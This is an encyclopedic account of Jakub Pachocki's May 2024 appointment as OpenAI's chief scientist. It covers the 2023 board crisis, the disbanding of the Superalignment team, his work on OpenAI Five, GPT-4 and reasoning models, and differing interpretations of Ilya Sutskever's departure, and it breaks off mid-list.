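# Jakub Pachocki's appointment as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024

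## The appointment and the six months before it

Jakub Pachocki is a Polish computer scientist who has been chief scientist of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, since 14 May 2024. That day OpenAI announced that Pachocki, then its director of research, would replace Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was leaving the company. In November 2023 Sutskever and three other board members had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pachocki had resigned in protest but returned by the end of that month. In the week of Pachocki's appointment, the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people lost both of its leaders, and news came out that the company had dissolved it.

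### Sutskever and the chief scientist's post

Sutskever had a reputation in the field well before OpenAI existed. He moved from the Soviet Union to Israel and then to Canada, studied at the University of Toronto, and co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system. The Decoder (2024) dates the breakthrough of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to that paper. He then worked at Google, and left in 2015 to found OpenAI with Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and several others. His first title there was research director (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). By 2023 he was chief scientist and one of six board members.

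The chief scientist holds the senior scientific post at OpenAI. The company's May 2024 announcement does not list the duties, but Sutskever described what he was handing over as "research leadership", and The Decoder called Pachocki the new head of research. The job did not come with a board seat, since Sutskever lost his in November 2023 and kept the title until May. The chief scientist also did not necessarily run the main research programme from day to day. In July 2023 OpenAI said that Sutskever's core research focus was now alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend and by values they would endorse. By that autumn, someone else was in charge of research on the company's major models.

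### Pachocki's promotion

Pachocki had worked at OpenAI since 2017 and had helped oversee GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT. On 18 November 2023, the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, that he had become director of research "in recent weeks". Citing two people familiar with the matter, it said the promotion moved him from a position below Sutskever to one alongside him.

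Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gave a similar account one day later in an email to colleagues. He wrote that Altman had promoted Pachocki, who "used to work for" Sutskever, and put him in charge of "the major model research directions". The email is among the documents from *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and an Indian trade site printed it in full under the title *Why Sam Altman was fired*.

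Sources disagree about when Pachocki became research director. Some biographies give 2021. OpenAI's description of him gives no date and links the directorship to both GPT-4 and OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game *Dota 2*. OpenAI Five played its last matches in 2019, so the description does not fit either date neatly. He may well have led research under a similar title for years before Altman raised him to Sutskever's level. That promotion is better documented, because two accounts from November 2023 describe it independently. Scott does not date it, but he says Pachocki's work sped up after the promotion and then sped up again "in the past few weeks", which suggests that the promotion happened in October 2023 or a little earlier.

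The change caused friction. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

### The November 2023 board crisis

By then Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, as he confirmed in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Before the vote he wrote a 52-page memo against Altman. He testified in his deposition that the board's independent directors had asked for it, and that he sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both came from policy research. With Sutskever they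 made a majority of four. The other two members were Altman and Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board.

By Scott's account, the four told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, of their plan late on Thursday 16 November. Murati called Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ten or fifteen minutes before the board spoke to Altman, and neither had heard about it before then. At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with all of the board except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman described the call in a post that Fortune (2023) reported that weekend, and said he learned shortly afterwards, in a separate call with Sutskever, that he had been removed from the board. In its public statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no details. Murati became interim chief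 executive.

Brockman quit that Friday night, and Pachocki soon after him. Scott wrote that Pachocki and many other researchers had first contacted Altman and Brockman to ask what had happened and to say they would resign. Two senior colleagues left with Pachocki. The Information identified them as Aleksander Madry, who headed a team that evaluated potential risks from AI, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher with seven years at the company.

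On Monday 20 November, Sutskever wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2023), that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". Almost the whole staff, about 770 people, signed a letter in which they said they would leave if the board did not bring Altman back. Metz (2023) recounts that on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal in principle to reinstate him and replace the board. The term "board crisis" usually refers to the five days that ended with this announcement, although Altman formally returned on 29 November.

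In a message to staff that day, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted for the removal to keep a seat. Sutskever would no longer serve on the board, but Altman wrote that he bore him "zero ill will" and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. He also wrote that he was happy "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" had rejoined "to move us and our research forward". Pachocki had therefore been away for twelve days at most.

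### From December to the announcement of 14 May

The discussions about Sutskever's future did not lead to a visible role. He stayed on the payroll but never returned to work, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI's Chief Scientist and Co-Founder Is Leaving the Company*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI chief scientist is leaving the company* notes that he shared nothing on X between reposting an OpenAI message in December and his farewell in May. When reporters asked about Sutskever at a press conference in March 2024, Altman said that he loved him and added, "I hope we work together for the rest of our careers."

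Semafor reported that Pachocki took over Sutskever's responsibilities after the crisis. If that is right, he had been doing much of the job for about six months when he received the title, and the May announcement changed less inside the research organisation than it seemed to from outside.

OpenAI (2024) published a short announcement, consisting of a message from Altman to the company and a paragraph about Pachocki. Altman began, "Ilya and OpenAI are going to part ways", which he called very sad. He described Sutskever as a guiding light of the field and a dear friend, whose warmth and compassion were less well known than his brilliance, and wrote that OpenAI would not be what it is without him. He said Sutskever had "something personally meaningful" to work on. He did not mention the November vote in the message.

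Altman called both Pachocki and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". He wrote that Pachocki had run many of OpenAI's most important projects, and that he was very confident Pachocki would lead the company to "rapid and safe progress" towards its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do anything the human brain can do.

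The paragraph about Pachocki credits him with leading the development of GPT-4 and OpenAI Five, and with fundamental research in the optimisation of deep learning and in large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a system to repeat what earns it rewards. It also calls him "instrumental in refocusing the company's vision towards scaling deep learning systems". Scaling means improving AI by training larger models with more data and computing power. The paragraph lists no work on safety or alignment, though the word "safe" occurs in Altman's message.

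Sutskever posted his own farewell on X the same day, and Okay.ng reproduces most of it. He wrote that he had decided to leave, whereas Altman had written of parting ways. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and now "under the excellent research leadership" of Pachocki. His endorsement of Altman is notable because he had told the independent directors six months earlier that Altman should go, though people seldom air grievances in farewell posts. He also had a personal connection to Pachocki, who considered him his mentor, according to The Decoder. Sutskever promised details of his next project in due time, and in June he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

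### The Superalignment team

Sutskever's departure also left the Superalignment team without one of its two leaders. OpenAI had set up the team on 5 July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI posed the problem as a question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Existing methods relied on people judging a model's output. These methods would fail once a system became much more capable than its judges, because they could no longer reliably tell whether its work was good. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical challenges and acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

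The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good at the work as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To make such a system trustworthy, the team would use AI models to help people evaluate other models on tasks too hard for people to check alone, and would study how well models generalised from supervised tasks to ones nobody could supervise. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

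OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured "to date", spread over four years. Later summaries often left out "to date", which limited the pledge to what OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a schedule that left most of it to the final year. Fortune's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

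The team lost its leaders within a day of the announcement about Pachocki. Hetzner's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024) reports that Leike posted "I resigned" on Tuesday 14 May, within hours of Sutskever's farewell. Other researchers concerned with safety had already left that year, including William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, for leaking information. Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes his post of 17 May, in which he wrote that "yesterday" had been his last day. In the same thread he criticised the company's priorities.

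Also on 17 May, a person familiar with the situation confirmed to CNBC that OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it (Field, *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks*, 2024). The day the team ceased to exist is less clear. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and that this change had begun "weeks ago" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). By the company's account, the reorganisation began before either leader resigned.

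John Schulman, another co-founder, became scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, which summarised a Bloomberg report. He left in August for Anthropic, a rival company that Leike had joined in May. The team's remaining members moved into broader research efforts. OpenAI still had employees working on safety in several parts of the company, and in the founding post it had described Superalignment as an addition to its work on current models such as ChatGPT. On 28 May, two weeks after Pachocki's appointment, OpenAI announced a new safety committee in a blog post. In the same post, Morris (2024) reported, the company revealed that it was training its "next frontier model", the successor to the one behind ChatGPT.

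## Pachocki's research record

Pachocki came to OpenAI from theoretical computer science, where researchers prove how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. As a student at the University of Warsaw, he won the 2012 Google Code Jam, an individual programming contest, and came second in the algorithm category of the TopCoder Open, according to Science in Poland's *Polish vice champions of TopCoder Open*. In May of that year, he was also on the Warsaw team that came second in the world finals of the main university programming contest, solving nine of the 12 problems, the same number as the winners, according to Communications of the ACM.

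He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he completed his doctorate under Gary Miller in 2016 with a thesis on faster algorithms for convex optimisation. Solving an optimisation problem means finding the point at which some quantity is smallest. The problem is convex when the quantity forms a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill ends up at the bottom.

### The geometric median

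One result from those years concerns the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a given set of points. A company that sends a separate van to each of its customers would want its depot there. Given n points a1, ..., an in d dimensions, the task is to find the x that minimises f(x) = ‖x − a1‖ + ... + ‖x − an‖, where ‖x − a1‖ is the straight-line distance from x to a1.

The geometric median can lie far from the average. Take four points in the plane: (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (97, 0). Their average is (24, 0), and its total distance to the four points is about 146. The geometric median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 97 = 100. No point has a smaller total, because any route from (−1, 0) to (97, 0) is at least 98 long and any route from (0, 1) to (0, −1) is at least 2 long. If the far point moves out to (997, 0), the average moves to (249, 0) but the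 geometric median stays at (0, 0). Statisticians value this resistance to outliers, which keeps the geometric median a good estimate even when almost half of the data is wrong.

In the early 1600s, Pierre de Fermat posed the problem of finding the point with the smallest total distance to three given points. Even for five points, no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots gives the answer, so algorithms look for a point whose total distance is at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, where ε is the error the user will accept. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that finds such a point in time O(nd log^3(1/ε)). The O means the running time grows no faster than a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. Since nd is the number of coordinates in the input, the algorithm takes little longer than reading the data, apart from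 the logarithmic factor.

Earlier algorithms were slow with either small errors or large inputs. A 2013 method had a running time bound of roughly d·n^(4/3)·ε^(−8/3), so tightening the error from 1% to 0.01% multiplied the bound by about 215,000. The same change multiplies log^3(1/ε) by eight. Older interior-point methods handled small errors well, but their running times grew much faster than the input size.

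Cohen and colleagues also started from an interior-point method. The total distance f has a sharp corner at each of the given points, so the method replaces f with a smoothed version controlled by a number t. When t is small, the smoothed problem is easy. As t grows, its solution moves along a curve, called the central path, that ends at the geometric median. Under standard theory, t can increase only slightly at a time, so the method needs about √n increases. Cohen and colleagues observed that when t increases by a constant factor, the solution may move far in one direction but barely moves in any other. Their algorithm therefore finds that direction, searches along it, and finishes with ordinary downhill steps. It needs only about log(n/ε) increases in t, each of which takes nearly linear time. For a rough answer, a simpler method based on random sampling is even faster.

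The paper lists its five authors, including Miller, alphabetically, so the order does not show who did what. It does not concern neural networks. Training a network is also an optimisation problem, but not a convex one, so guarantees of this kind do not carry over. Pachocki was trained in optimisation before he joined OpenAI, but his later work there depended much more on experiments than on proofs.

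### OpenAI Five

Pachocki's first large project at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five players each defend a base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its units. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game involves about 20,000 decisions, each with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, compared with 150 moves in a game of Go.

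OpenAI Five learned by playing itself. Five copies of one neural network, with about 159 million adjustable numbers, controlled the five characters on a team. They played 80% of their training games against the latest version of the network and the rest against older versions. A win came too late in a game to show much about any single decision, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate results such as collecting resources, and subtracted the opponents' rewards. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, increased the likelihood of choices that turned out better than expected, in small steps so that one unusual batch of games could not undo earlier learning.

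None of these techniques was new, and Berner and colleagues attributed the result to scale. Training ran for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Each update drew on one to three million moments of play, in batches 50 to 150 times larger than those used for AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten a world champion in 2016. More computing did not speed up training proportionally, though. In small experiments early in training, batches eight times larger reached the same skill only about 2.5 times faster.

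On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The following week, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned; it won 99.0% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. The system was superhuman at a reduced version of the game, which had 17 of the usual 117 characters, and hand-written rules rather than the network chose the order in which it bought items.

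The paper has 25 authors, including Sutskever. Its contribution list credits Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who later resigned alongside him, with setting the research direction throughout and developing the first version of Rapid, the software that spread the training over many machines.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 learned mainly through pretraining, in which a model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A training run at GPT-4's scale costs too much to repeat with different settings. The team therefore needed training methods that behaved the same way in small runs as in large ones, so that it could use small runs to choose the settings and predict the large run's results.

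OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the team tested this. It measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, on OpenAI's own internal code. It then fitted the results of small runs to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss at the end of training and C is the amount of computing used. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing removes because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant a scales the loss above that floor, and b, a negative number, sets how fast that loss shrinks as C grows. OpenAI gave no values for the constants, but suppose, for illustration, that a = 1, b = −0.1 and c = 1, and that C is 1 for the smallest run. The loss is then 2.00 for that run, 1.63 with 100 times the computing and 1.40 with 10,000 times. Each hundredfold increase in computing removes about 37% of the remaining loss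 above the floor.

The small runs used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made its forecast shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to it. The formula came from earlier work by Henighan and colleagues. The GPT-4 team's achievement was to train models whose loss followed that formula across four orders of magnitude of compute.

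Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the team also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Other abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning task, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

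The report's contribution list names 18 core contributors to pretraining and gives Pachocki two titles, "Overall lead, optimization lead". Sidor was vice lead for optimisation, and two other people led the forecasts of GPT-4's abilities. John Schulman led reinforcement learning and alignment, and Jan Leike was one of two alignment co-leads. Other groups worked on images and long documents. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that Pachocki had spearheaded GPT-4's development, a broader role than the list records. But by OpenAI's own measurements, pretraining was the larger part of the achievement, since the model did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before the later training as after it. The later training, which Pachocki did not lead, made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content.

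When reporters asked in March 2023 how OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to make things up, Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Pachocki said the model's larger size and larger training dataset seemed to explain part of the improvement, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Pachocki has called what such models do "a form of reasoning", though not necessarily the same as human reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*.

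Pachocki begins the story with a project named RLSlow in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website. In mid-2023, a few months before Altman promoted him, the project produced the first results that convinced the researchers they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and Sidor spent that night at the office. By his account, they were thinking less about benchmark numbers than about the prospect of machines smarter than people within their lifetimes, and about how to alert others to it.

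OpenAI has not published its full training method, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general approach and names o1, the model that came out of this work, as one of the first two successes with it. Training starts from a pretrained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the program gives a reward if the answer is right. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions or judge individual steps.

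OpenAI Five had started from scratch and needed months of play to become good at one game. A pretrained language model already has broad knowledge and can write passable explanations, so reinforcement learning has far more to build on. In that sense, reasoning models combined the two kinds of work that Pachocki had led before. Other labs had the same idea, and Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination "a holy grail for many leading AI labs".

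OpenAI first released the result to the public on 12 September 2024, four months after Pachocki became chief scientist, as an early version called o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the training taught the model to detect its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. Scaling had mostly concerned training until then, but developers could now also use more computing power while the model worked on an answer.

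GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 9.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, on a single try. o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1 solved 74.4%. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, which hardly changes the comparison. But human raters did not prefer o1-preview for some writing tasks. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview, and by September 2026 Pachocki was describing reasoning models that operate computers and carry out research projects.

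Business Insider's *OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki leads AI project Strawberry* (2024) says that Pachocki worked closely with Sutskever on a model known as Q* and later as Strawberry, which was probably the same line of research as RLSlow. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, the researcher Daniel Selsam led a new team to extend the 2023 breakthrough, and its work became part of o1. OpenAI's published credits for o1 list seven research leaders, including Pachocki and Sidor, and mark another of them, Jerry Tworek, as the overall lead. Sutskever is one of 21 "foundational contributors", and well over a hundred other people appear below them. Pachocki's role in o1 therefore stood out less than his role in GPT-4's pretraining, and it was probably greatest at the start.

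### Did Pachocki turn OpenAI towards scaling?

OpenAI's announcement called Pachocki "instrumental" in refocusing the company on scaling. The best evidence for this comes from the *Dota 2* project. In his blog post *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman recalls that most people then believed reinforcement learning did not scale, and that Pachocki and Sidor decided to scale it up anyway, as a baseline, to see where it broke. Altman is not a neutral source, since he chose Pachocki for the job. But the contribution list in the *Dota 2* paper, which OpenAI published more than four years before the appointment, also credits the two men with the research direction.

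Pachocki writes in his essay that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, the year he joined. The company then sought far more computing power than it had planned for and concentrated its research on a few directions that could use that much.

But he does not claim the change as his own. He writes "we" throughout, and traces the lesson to several projects that all improved with scale: self-play, robotics and language modelling with an older type of neural network. He calls the language work the most notable in retrospect, because it led to the GPT models. OpenAI also already had Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper, so it hardly needed a newcomer to introduce the idea. "Instrumental" is fair if it means that Pachocki ran one of the experiments that persuaded OpenAI to scale up, and then led the pretraining of the model that best justified that decision.

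At OpenAI, Pachocki has mostly made existing methods work at scales nobody had tried, which matches his view of how the field advances. In *An Alien Mind* he describes new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says that progress on them tends to correlate with access to computing power.

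## Three readings of the change

OpenAI presented Pachocki's appointment as an orderly handover to the man already leading its research. Six months earlier, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, had described Pachocki as winning a rivalry with Ilya Sutskever, whom he replaced. Many people who worked on AI safety saw the change as the loss of their most senior ally at the company. These readings partly concern different questions, so more than one can be right.

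### An orderly handover

Pachocki was Sutskever's obvious successor. He had led GPT-4's pretraining and run the main research programme since the autumn, while Sutskever had not worked at the company in six months. Altman names Pachocki and Sidor as two people "that OpenAI would not be OpenAI without".

Sutskever's own explanation also supports OpenAI's account. When one of Musk's lawyers asked him in October 2025 why he had left, he said he "had a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. He described the purpose of Safe Superintelligence similarly, as "a new and different kind of research" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). This fits his farewell post, in which he promised details of his next project. The day after that post, Fortune (2024) wrote that he seemed to be leaving for other interests rather than because of safety concerns.

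He had financial reasons to speak well of OpenAI. In May 2026 he told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November, Reuters reported. At the deposition, he also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But his explanation for leaving deserves some weight, because he confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and so was hardly protecting the company's chief executive.

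Sutskever's testimony about why he left is also very short. The lawyer questioning him went straight on to the value of his shares and did not ask why he could not have pursued the vision at OpenAI, or whether he would have left if the board crisis had never happened. An OpenAI lawyer said at the trial that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the crisis, despite attempts to repair the relationship, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever told the court that he had felt "a great deal of ownership of OpenAI" and had put his life into it. He estimated that he last spoke to each of the two men some months after he left. Still, "orderly" describes Pachocki's side of the handover much better than Sutskever's.

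### The end of a rivalry

Scott sent his email to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, at 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman. He copied Nadella and other executives. He wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over several issues, and described two of them (*Why Sam Altman was fired*).

One source of tension was computing power. OpenAI's Applied division, which handled products such as ChatGPT, had been so successful that it received staff and GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Researchers wanted those chips too, and blamed Applied when they had to wait. Scott considered this natural and had seen it everywhere he had worked. He thought the researchers failed to appreciate that they would have had far fewer GPUs without Applied.

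The other issue was "deeply personal" to Sutskever. Scott wrote that Pachocki, more than Sutskever, had been making the breakthroughs that drove the company forward, and that Pachocki had solved a problem on which Sutskever had spent years "with little or no progress". Sutskever had "a very, very hard time" seeing a former subordinate become the leader. That December, The New York Times reported that Sutskever had threatened to quit after the promotion, which his lawyer denied.

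Scott did not name the problem. It may have been how to train reasoning models at scale, but this is an inference from the RLSlow project's first convincing results, which came a few months earlier. If so, Scott probably understated Sutskever's role, because OpenAI later credited Sutskever as a foundational contributor to o1.

Scott's account also warrants caution because he was offering his "best understanding" of events at a company where he did not work, and his email gives no sign that he had spoken to Sutskever. Microsoft had also taken a side by then. GeekWire reports that on the Saturday evening, Nadella had sent Altman a plan for a new Microsoft subsidiary that could support him. Scott was briefing colleagues who were trying to limit the damage, and he defended Altman throughout. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails published his email in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026)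 under the heading "why the OpenAI board really fired Sam Altman", which is a stronger claim than Scott's knowledge could support.

#### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had given the independent directors a different explanation. On the first page of his 52-page memo, he accused Altman of lying to his executives, undermining them and "pitting his execs against one another". He summarised the part about Pachocki as Altman "lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". He testified that the lying referred to conflicting things Altman had told him and Pachocki. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had perceived that as lying, but his own lawyer cut off the questioning before he could answer.

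Much of the memo rested on second-hand evidence. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that it had not occurred to him to check her claims with several of the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The Pachocki episode is a partial exception because Sutskever knew what Altman had told him personally, but he would still have needed Pachocki or someone else to tell him what Altman had told Pachocki.

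Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives a more specific version in a book about Altman. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes an excerpt as saying that Altman promised both men they could direct the company's research, which led to months of lost productivity. Murati described the same habit at the trial, testifying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Her testimony shows that she stood by the complaint, but it is not independent support for the memo as a whole, since she supplied so much of it.

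Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Scott and Sutskever disagreed mainly about who was to blame. If Altman had promised Sutskever and Pachocki the same job, promoting Pachocki would have looked to Sutskever like a broken promise. Sutskever could have resented the promotion and also been right about how Altman handled it. Pachocki resigned within hours of Altman's removal, so he evidently did not think Altman deserved to lose his job.

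#### Was the promotion the cause?

The promotion cannot be the whole reason for Sutskever's vote, because it came shortly before the vote and Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had not been planning it, because it "didn't seem feasible" until a series of departures left the board without a majority that was "obviously friendly with Sam".

This seems to conflict with Hagey's account, in which Sutskever started looking to replace Altman when Altman made the double promise. Both accounts can be right if Altman made the promises well before he gave Pachocki the new position, or if the dispute led Sutskever to plan something he had already wanted. Either way, the quarrel over research leadership probably mattered, but Sutskever distrusted Altman before the promotion.

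Karen Hao also describes a broader loss of faith. Her book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025). People familiar with Sutskever's thinking told her that by mid-2023 he doubted OpenAI could reach AGI, or be trusted with it, while Altman led it, according to a passage reproduced on Slashdot. He felt that Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound safety decisions less likely.

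The other directors had their own reasons. McCauley agreed in a deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and Pachocki's promotion was not among them (Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). A lawyer put the incidents to her one by one, so the list may not be complete. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns. His motives therefore matter more than one vote in four would suggest, especially as the three independent directors did not have a majority on the board of six without him.

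None of this directly explains why Sutskever left in May 2024. By then he had lost his board seat, and Pachocki was running the research. Returning would have meant accepting an arrangement that, by Scott's account, he had found hard to bear. That may have made a new company more attractive, but there is no public evidence of hostility between the two men. Sutskever blamed Altman in the memo, not Pachocki, and he praised Pachocki's leadership when he left.

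### The loss of a safety advocate

Leike gave much fuller reasons for leaving than Sutskever did. In his thread of 17 May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His most widely quoted criticism was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

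Others had similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, said he had resigned after losing confidence in the company. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Bloomberg in June that people like Sutskever wanted "significant resources to be spent on safety" and that people interested in profits, like Altman, did not (Fortune (2024)). By September, Fortune (2024) was reporting Kokotajlo's estimate that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within several months.

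Sutskever took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. According to Hao's book, he told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments everywhere would want the technology and the scientists would need protection. At the trial, he said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", WIRED reported.

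#### The promised computing power

OpenAI's records could settle only one of the complaints, the one about computing power. Fortune's sources said that the leadership repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for GPUs, even though the team was far below the 20% of computing power it had been promised. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The percentage alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI had meant to spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have been due only about 4% in its ten months, and even less if OpenAI had meant to leave most of the computing power until the final year. The refused requests are stronger evidence. A team that did not need its share yet would not have been asking for more GPUs, and Leike, who knew what it needed, said publicly that the shortage had made the research harder.

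Scott's email shows that researchers elsewhere in OpenAI also had to wait for GPUs, so the refusals don't necessarily mean that the leadership singled out safety work. But the pledge was supposed to protect this team from having to compete for chips. If the team still had to do so every quarter, the pledge was not working, whatever the final percentage would have been.

Replying on X, Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. Brockman followed with a longer post on behalf of himself and Altman, defending OpenAI's record on preparing for AGI and releasing models safely. He wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Neither man said how much computing power the team had received.

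#### Did Sutskever leave over safety?

Nothing in Sutskever's testimony supports the idea that he voted to remove Altman after seeing an alarming technical breakthrough. The question "What did Ilya see?", which became popular online in the months after the board crisis, implied that he had. Sutskever said at the trial that an environment in which executives lack correct information does not help a company reach "any grand goal", and he agreed that this included building AGI safely.

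Sutskever also sometimes disagreed with the directors most concerned about safety. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that, as he recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. During the crisis weekend, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this, while the other directors were much more open to it.

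The blogger thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI's approach to safety, goes further and argues that Altman's allies spread a false story in which "the safety people" had tried to destroy the company. In that view, the board removed Altman for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, above all for misleading people. This is mostly convincing, but it separates honesty from safety too neatly. Four of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed involved safety oversight:

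- The board failed to agree on adding an AI safety expert, and Altman's delays made the directors more concerned.
- Altman told the board that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved only one, according to Hagey's reporting.
- A test of GPT-4 went ahead in India without that safety board's review, and Altman did not tell the directors.
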